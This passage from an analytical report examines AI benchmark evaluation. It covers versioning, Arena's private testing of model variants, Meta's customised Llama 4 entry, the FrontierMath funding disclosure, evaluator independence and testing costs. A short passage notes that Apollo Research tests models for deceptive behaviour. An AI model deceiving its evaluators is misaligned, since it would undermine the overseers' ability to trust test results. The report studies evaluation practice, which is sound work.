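The evaluator gets this improvement even if it has only coding tasks, as long as the developer doesn't know this. If the developer correctly suspects that coding is more likely, with an 80% chance, it puts 94% of its effort into coding and the average falls to 0.61.

Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

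where π(f) is the probability that the developer gives to task f, and B is the most that two models can differ on any task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. In the 80% case, TV is 0.3 and B is 1, so the limit is 1.2. The real loss is only 0.10, and no loss could exceed 1. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee unless the developer's expectations are already close to what matters.

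Secrecy also wears off. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards, the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tests. Using fewer tasks slows this down but makes the score noisier, with a variance of about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. The evaluator can recover by adding subjects it has neglected, for example after users complain about failures that its tests had missed. If it corrects a share ρ of its test in each round and there are N possible tasks, Truong and colleagues recommend

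k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

tasks per round. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a σ of 0.5, this comes to between three and four. The standard error would then be about 27 points, which is useless for comparing two leading models. The formula gives equal weight to noise and to society's loss, so an evaluator that has to publish a ranking would need far more tasks.

In simulations based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the worst outcomes came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks do this. The simulated developers behave as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how real companies would respond.

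### Version numbers, change logs and rescoring

A version number lets readers check whether two scores came from the same tasks. In the example with 100 flawed tasks, the same model would score 66% on the old version and 70% on a fully repaired one. Without version numbers, readers could mistake the four-point difference for progress. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI explained in a footnote that its new scores on Humanity's Last Exam differed slightly from those in an earlier post because it had used an older version of the test.

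Terminal-Bench (2026) is a good example of how to publish repairs. Its team changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, released in May, and published the effect on the pass rates of several combinations of agent and model. Some tasks that no agent had solved before now had successful runs. The team also credited the people who had reported flaws. The developer Z.ai had contributed to 11 of the repairs, and the team thanked Anthropic, among others.

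Under this arrangement, developers can use their staff and records to find flaws, but someone else approves each repair and applies it to everyone. If the change log also lists who reported each flaw and whether the repair raised or lowered scores, readers can see when a company reports only flaws that lower its own scores.

After a benchmark changes, someone has to update the old scores. The owners can regrade saved answers if they only removed tasks or corrected tests, but they have to rerun the models if they changed the instructions or the execution environment. When Epoch AI upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It reran key models and left results from earlier versions out of its default graph. Its log records whether it expected each later change to affect scores.

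A central evaluator can usually correct past scores more easily, because it has the saved answers of every model it has tested. Developers' scores could also be corrected under common rules if developers deposited their models' answers with the benchmark's owners. When a developer has published only a total score, nobody else can correct it.

To find both tests that reject correct answers and tests that accept incorrect ones, auditors need to check a random sample of all tasks, including those the models pass. Good records alone don't ensure this. If 10% of the tasks in a large benchmark have tests that are too lenient, a random sample of 100 tasks would contain about ten of them, and the auditor could estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points. An audit that starts from the tasks models fail could miss nearly all the lenient tests.

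Random audits are harder if the tasks are secret. Outsiders found many of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro and TAU-bench because they could read the tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce accountability. An evaluator could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, along with the models' answers. Outsiders could then check the old scores, although developers would also learn more about what later tasks might look like.

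## Whether the central evaluator can be trusted

An outside evaluator is fairer than developers testing their own models only if it treats every developer alike. The most detailed public dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a ranking that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Visitors write the prompts, so there is no fixed set of tasks. Each visitor reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models.

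The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is the logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote, ignoring ties.

### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million votes and tracked 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers tested many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, saw all the scores and released only the variant they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs between January and March 2025. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 16 more on the site's separate ranking for image tasks.

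Developers also get data from the votes, because the site sends each visitor's prompt to both models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. One reason was that the site showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests, while the highest share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Another reason was that a developer that ran its own model saw every prompt, but one whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data.

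Old prompts are useful to developers because Arena's visitors repeat them. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To measure what a developer could gain, they trained a small model on three mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it beat a model from Meta 23.5% of the time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training improved its results on Arena prompts but not its general knowledge. An AI model judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the real site.

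Most of the team worked for Cohere, an AI company that had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed them too rarely. This interest, which the team disclosed, is a reason to check their interpretation, but when the operators replied, they did not dispute the count of Meta's variants.

### How much private testing can inflate a score

Picking the best of several equally good variants inflates an Arena score just as picking the best checkpoint inflates a benchmark score. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, luck gives each variant's score a standard error of about

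SE = (400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) = 347 / √n

which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest of 27 scores lies, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The table shows how much too high the best score would be.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
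| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation. In their summary, they say that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't both be right. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the variants' scores differ only by luck.

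But a developer's variants are rarely equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 1,000 votes, the best of 27 will score about 46 points above the average variant. Around 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. Fresh votes remove the luck, as LMArena says, but a rival that tests only one variant still misses the 35 points. LMArena considers testing several variants a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But this testing selects the model that Arena's voters like most, which may not be the best in other respects.

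Singh and colleagues also tried the method on LMArena. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. But a developer that could discard the lower score would still have gained several places from this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

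### The operators' reply and the special Llama 4

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine variants since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to Singh and colleagues. The two sides barely disagree on this point, since Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

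The operators also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that a company could still enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer.

A dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, a few weeks before the paper came out, had already shown that publishing one score isn't enough. Meta's entry reached second place in April 2025, but it was an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the one it offered for download. The operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

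More votes would not have corrected Meta's first score, because voters preferred the experimental version. The operators had to check that the model on the site was the one available to the public.

### What Arena has changed

Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that previews a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it doesn't, Arena takes the score down until it can test the public version. Arena now also lists every model it has retired. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although Arena had officially retired only 47.

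The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. With 1,000 votes per variant, that limit would reduce the inflation due to luck from 22 points, for Meta's 27 variants, to 9. Arena still lets developers test multiple variants and gives them the results privately. It also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models.

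Arena labels a score "preliminary" if it collected the votes before the model's release. LMArena's earlier version of the policy applied the label only to developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, and removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers all developers but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are "enough" to remove the label. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 1,000 old ones with a 22-point error would reduce the error to about 7 points.

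### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A central evaluator can also depend on one of the companies it tests. Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

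Epoch AI later gave more detail. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50. If a model did much better on the other 250, this would be evidence that it had learned from the solutions. The check works only for large effects. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

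√( 0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50) ) = 0.067, or 6.7 points,

so the scores would have to differ by about 13 points to be significant. For Tier 4, Epoch AI kept back a larger share, and withheld the questions as well as the solutions.

OpenAI could benefit without breaking its promise, because its staff could see what kinds of mathematics the benchmark covered and prepare a model for them, while rivals could not. But the funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had announced. The secrecy did more damage than the payment, because readers who know about a funder can at least take it into account.

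### Evaluators' own mistakes

An honest independent tester can still get the scores wrong. When Kapoor and colleagues analysed the logs from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that one scaffold for the customer service test TAU-bench had leaked answers to the models, and they discarded that scaffold. A reader who saw only the scores could not have noticed the leak.

Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified were too low until an upgrade in February 2026 raised them. Epoch AI doesn't say by how much on average. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the execution environments and the limits on how much text a model could process at once, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Anyone who had compared the earlier scores with developers' own would have seen a gap that Epoch AI had partly caused, and might have concluded that the developers were exaggerating.

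A mistake that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but some mistakes affect only one company's models. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had miscounted the tokens Google's models used for reasoning. It did not expect any existing scores to change, because it had not yet tested the affected models on the new version. If it had missed the bug, Google's models might have been able to reason for longer than their rivals before reaching the limit.

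Both evaluators found and reported these faults themselves. This is a good sign, but it also means that readers relied on the evaluators to check their own work. Outsiders can check it too if the evaluator publishes its logs.

### Who pays the evaluators

Arena had no commercial product in early 2025, when Singh and colleagues found that it was favouring large developers. They suspect the problems grew gradually from design choices and concessions to certain large companies. An evaluator that needs developers' newest models to attract visitors can therefore become dependent on those developers without taking their money.

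Since then, developers have also become Arena's customers. In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of how models perform with its users, and by June 2026 its income was running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

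A developer that buys a detailed account of what voters like from Arena can train its next model to match those preferences. This gives paying customers the kind of advantage that Singh and colleagues found in access to prompts, and it can distort the ranking even if Arena doesn't alter any scores.

Two of Arena's investors also own parts of companies it evaluates. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, which valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI. Nobody has shown that either firm influenced a ranking.

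Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses and private tests to AI companies. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay for a place in the public ranking. They also said that Artificial Analysis tests models through accounts that don't carry its name, which makes it harder for a developer to serve it a special version. Arena could have used a similar check on Llama 4 Maverick once the model was public.

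Vals AI says it runs all of its own evaluations. But its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* announces that four search companies, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, have joined as "partners" on an index that ranks search tools. Vals AI promises the same settings for everyone and uses a private test set. It doesn't say in the announcement whether the partners pay or helped to design the test, which a reader would need to know to judge how independent the index is.

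Scale AI has a more obvious conflict of interest. It sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on a set of private leaderboards called SEAL. Meta has owned 49% of the company since June 2025. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that depends mainly on grants, but it has also taken commissions from AI companies, as with FrontierMath.

Being paid by the companies it tests need not disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But AI evaluators have no equivalent of the board that oversees US auditors. Until they do, the most useful disclosure would be the share of their income that comes from each company they rank. An evaluator can afford to lose OpenAI's payments if they make up 2% of its income, but may not be able to if they make up 40%.

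### Secret test sets

Conflicts of interest matter more when outsiders can't see the test. An evaluator has good reason to hide its tasks, because developers may train on anything public. An early sign of this was that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. But a secret test can contain wrong answers, or favour a client's products, without anyone noticing. Epoch AI, for example, took more than a year and a half to report the errors in FrontierMath, which was mostly private.

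In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise. They would keep a benchmark's content private, such as the questions and the answer key, and publish its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

One proposed model for a central evaluator is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside experts review the test for fairness and consistency. Scale AI's SEAL also keeps its datasets secret, but unlike the College Board, it reveals little about its design beyond the broad categories of tasks. Stanford's HELM publishes everything, which makes it easy to check but vulnerable to contamination.

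An evaluator that tests a closed model can't easily keep its questions secret, because it has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this problem in its face recognition tests by having companies hand over their software, which it runs on images they never see. AI developers are unlikely to hand over their most valuable models, so an evaluator has to either rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or replace the questions regularly.

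The proposal is also unclear about whether the scoring rules would be public. Truong and colleagues say the rule for marking an answer and the method of combining marks into a total should be hidden, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria as part of the design, which they want to publish. Publishing the scoring rules is better because outsiders could then spot an overly strict grader, like the one that rejected "5 dollars", without seeing the questions.

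Publishing the design would not expose a wrong answer key, though. For that, the evaluator could let outside experts check a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, a sample of 30 has a

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

or 96% chance of including at least one. The experts also have to recognise the fault when they see it, which is difficult in research-level mathematics. They should not work for any of the companies in the ranking, and the evaluator should not be able to stop them from publishing the error rate.

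### Access and independence

An evaluator that wants more access than customers have needs the developer's cooperation, which the developer can withdraw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

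Publicly funded evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, but they would still need developers' cooperation. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 recalls that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium. The evaluators needed to work inside and alongside the leading AI companies, but the small team lacked the funding and access to do so.

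Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, now wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

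This argument is strong for safety testing, although Apollo has an interest in it because Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is weaker for benchmark rankings, for which evaluators mainly need the version that customers will get. Embedding also makes an evaluator more dependent on the company it tests, because it needs the company's permission to stay there for months.

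Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised access.

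An evaluator can use its access to give readers evidence about a benchmark score. Without revealing any tasks, it can publish which version it tested, how many other versions it tried, who chose the settings and whether the developer could block the result. Arena's policy covers the version tested well, but readers don't learn how many variants a developer withdrew. If they knew that a score was the best of 27, they could at least allow for it.

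Governments may soon decide whether evaluators get access to AI models. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If the law required developers to cooperate, an evaluator could publish a bad result without fear of losing access to the next model. But if developers could still choose and pay their own evaluator, they could replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

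## What evaluation costs, who bears it and how long it takes

An evaluator that has access to a model still has to pay for the tests. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), or about $1.84 per run. Each run was one attempt at one task. Newer models on longer tasks can cost several times as much per attempt.

### The price of a score

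Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, added up the fees for 242 full runs on HAL's benchmarks, where a full run takes one agent through every task in a benchmark. The total was about $46,000, or $190 per full run. Testing one agent on all the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. (Ndzomga writes of eight benchmarks, but the cost table lists seven, with medians that add up to $790.)

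The median full run cost $22 on the customer service test TAU-bench and $276 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites. The most expensive run, on the general-assistant test GAIA, cost $2,829. Spending more didn't always help. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents with different models and scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web. One cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, and the other cost $171 and solved 42%.

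HAL's original nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis has newer figures from its Intelligence Index, which now gives about 60% of its weight to agent tasks. Testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort took an average of $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $10.85 per task for Anthropic's model at the second-highest effort, almost six times HAL's average. The Index figures are weighted averages, so multiplying them by the number of tasks doesn't give the total cost.

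Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task at the same effort when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in September. Anthropic had not changed its prices since then, so most of the fourfold rise probably came from longer tasks in the new version of the index.

Costs can grow faster than the length of a task, because the scaffold typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over 10 steps and 5.05 million over 100. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and saved. At Fable 5.1's prices, new text costs $12.50 per million tokens to process and save, and $0.25 per million to reread. The 10-step task then costs $0.14 and the 100-step task costs $2.49, about 18 times as much, before any charge for what the model writes.

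Even a test made up only of questions can be expensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* puts the cost of one run of Humanity's Last Exam with that model at about $2,174, or roughly $1 per question.

Testing on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles costs far more. According to R&D World, testing GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with OpenAI's memory features. The setup with memory features scored 37 points higher and cost 28% less. ARC Prize publishes both scores, so testing this one model cost $44,915. That is more than HAL's whole first round, even though each score came from a single run.

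Hugging Face calculates that running every attempt eight times would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Random error falls more slowly than the cost rises, because halving it takes four times as many trials.

An evaluator on a budget therefore has to choose what to repeat. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each, but runs its own 91 business tasks, in which an agent can take up to 500 turns, only once. Anthropic ran 15 trials per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for its September system card. With Miller's even spread of difficulty, a difference between two models' scores on those 66 tasks has to be 8 points to be significant with three trials per task, but only 3.6 points with 15.

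### Fixed costs and duplicated work

Someone has to get a benchmark working before the first run. Kapoor and colleagues report that this could take one person a week for a single benchmark, partly because many benchmarks had no standard harness. Their shared harness cut the work to hours. Building it was a large project, since they had to write software to manage hundreds of virtual machines and fix bugs in other people's tools.

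As an example with invented numbers, suppose five developers have one model each and ten benchmarks matter. Setting up a benchmark costs $3,000 (roughly a week of an engineer's time), or $300 with a shared harness. A full run costs $1,000.

| Who runs the tests | Setups | Full runs | Cost without shared harness | Cost with shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer tests all five models | 50 | 250 | $400,000 | $265,000 |
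| Every developer tests only its own model | 50 | 50 | $200,000 | $65,000 |
| A central evaluator tests all five models | 10 | 50 | $80,000 | $53,000 |
| A central evaluator tests all five, and developers also test their own | 60 | 100 | $280,000 | $118,000 |

The central evaluator spends a fifth as much as five developers that all test one another's models. But developers rarely do that, as Türkoğlu found for open-weight models. If each developer tests only its own model and uses the shared harness, the central evaluator saves only $12,000.

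In practice, central testing would save nothing, because developers need their own results during training and would keep running the tests. It would add $53,000 to the $65,000 they already spend, in return for scores that can be compared across systems.

Outside checks on self-run tests cost less. An auditor that repeated five of the 50 full runs would pay $5,000, plus at most $1,500 to set up the benchmarks with the shared harness. It would also need staff to read the records of the other 45.

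Hugging Face describes an AI company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist all paying for overlapping tests because each publishes little more than a total score. It recommends sharing the detailed results in a common format called Every Eval Ever. It also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. Evaluators can do both, but the claim is doubtful for agent benchmarks. Using a result twice halves the cost, while Hugging Face itself reports that choosing fewer tasks can cut it by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

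### Ways to spend less

Question-and-answer benchmarks can be made much smaller. Hugging Face cites research that cut the computing needed for Stanford's HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they start with fewer tasks and each attempt is long and unpredictable.

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. A task that nearly every agent solves, or that nearly every agent fails, does little to distinguish them. In the statistical model behind the method, the information from a task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task that agents solve half the time and 0.09 for one they solve 90% of the time.

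The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On the six with cost data, it would save about $447 of the $723 it typically costs to test one agent. Ndzomga tested the best selection method for each benchmark on scaffolds that were new to it, and about 90% of pairs of agents came out in the same order as on the full benchmark. The pairs that switched places are probably those with the closest scores, and those are often the leading models that readers most want to compare. Predictions of the full score also became much less accurate with new scaffolds, so an evaluator that uses the filter should publish a ranking without scores.

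The filter's advantage over picking tasks at random varies by benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with those from the full benchmark, compared with 0.78 for random tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both methods reached 0.98. The filter failed on SciCode, a scientific programming test, where only four of the 65 tasks were in the right range.

A filtered benchmark also takes work to set up and maintain. The evaluator must first run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to find out which tasks to keep. If a new model is much stronger than earlier ones, it may solve nearly all of the remaining tasks, and the filter will have removed the harder tasks that could be used to measure how far ahead it is. Ndzomga recommends going back to the full benchmark after such a jump. Models have recently improved so fast that this could happen several times a year.

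Hardy and colleagues would spread a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks. They project that using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. If they are right, an evaluator would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 83% of the time instead of 73%.

By one estimate, running all of HAL's tests costs more than $47,000, and a balanced selection of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. Using only 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, which is 83% less than the full set. Reliability would be about 0.71, enough to order 82% of pairs correctly. Spending the extra $11,000 on the larger selection would put only one or two more pairs in every hundred in the correct order.

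The loss is much greater for someone who cares about a single benchmark. A model that solves half of 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a company choosing a coding agent would learn little from the coding score. The projection also leaves out setup costs. HAL had already set up its nine benchmarks, but a new evaluator would pay $3,000 for each, or $27,000 in total, before its first run.

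Running a model at lower effort also saves money. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and 65 at its second-highest effort, which cost 28% less per task. At its lowest effort, it used an eleventh of the tokens and scored 58. Limits on computing can also change how fast the field seems to be advancing, according to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that both GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded.

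### How late independent results arrive

Delay also matters, because a score is of little use to a buyer who has already chosen a model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) says that independent verification follows a release by weeks to months, but gives no measurements for this. The newest models in the paper date from April 2026.

Evaluators had results for some later models ready on launch day. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 before its release and published the results at launch on June 9. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which also drew on pre-release tests, came out on July 9, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also had early access to Fable 5.1. ARC Prize dates its GPT-6.2 results to November 17, the day Artificial Analysis published its own, but ARC Prize's date could be that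 of the model's release rather than the test.

These models are prominent and their developers cooperated, so we can't conclude from them that independent results are usually prompt. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed ARC Prize's private puzzles. Readers could therefore get one independent result for Fable 5 on launch day but didn't know when ARC Prize's would come. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI's score came 119 days after OpenAI's announcement, mostly because the model wasn't public for most of that time.

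Computing time rarely justifies such delays. If each of Artificial Analysis' 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 used its full eight hours, they would take 66 days one after another but only eight hours if run all at once. HAL's harness similarly cut evaluations from weeks to hours. Waiting for access and checking the results are more likely causes, and checking is worth some delay because providers often have faults to fix when a model is new.

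A delay of two months matters more now that developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and had released a successor by November 17, 75 days later. An independent score that took 60 days to produce would have applied to OpenAI's newest model for only about two weeks.

### Who gains and who pays

Large developers can afford any of the three arrangements. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the two ARC-AGI-3 runs together would add less than 0.1% to that cost. Large developers gain most from self-reporting, which lets them choose the settings and have a score ready at launch. Central testing would take away some of that control without saving them much money.

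Small developers pay the same fees as large ones from much smaller budgets, and readers are less likely to believe their results. Small developers therefore gain the most from a central evaluator that pays to test every model. If the evaluator charges for testing, or tests only the models that attract readers, they may be worse off than before.

Academics gain from central testing when the evaluator publishes the result of every attempt. Hardy's team and Ndzomga both based their studies on HAL's public data without paying to repeat the runs. When developers publish only totals, academic groups that want to study the results have to rerun the tests, which many can't afford to do.

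Central testing gives buyers comparable scores, and some evaluators, such as HAL and Artificial Analysis, also report what each model costs to run. One agent did slightly better than another on Online-Mind2Web for a ninth of the price, a difference that a table listing only accuracy would not show. But no single buyer has much reason to fund a score that everyone can read for free, so the money has to come from grants, subscriptions or the developers, which can create conflicts of interest. Even a well-known project can struggle to keep up. By April 2026, HAL had paused tests of new models to work on the reliability of its results.

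Common rules shift most of the cost back to developers. Terminal-Bench 2.1's rules call for at least five trials per task, or 445 attempts across its 89 tasks. These would cost $819 at HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, and $4,828 at the $10.85 per attempt that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.1. OpenAI could easily pay either amount, but the second could keep a student team off the leaderboard. A benchmark's owners could pay for such teams' runs, and ten grants of that size would cost less than $50,000.
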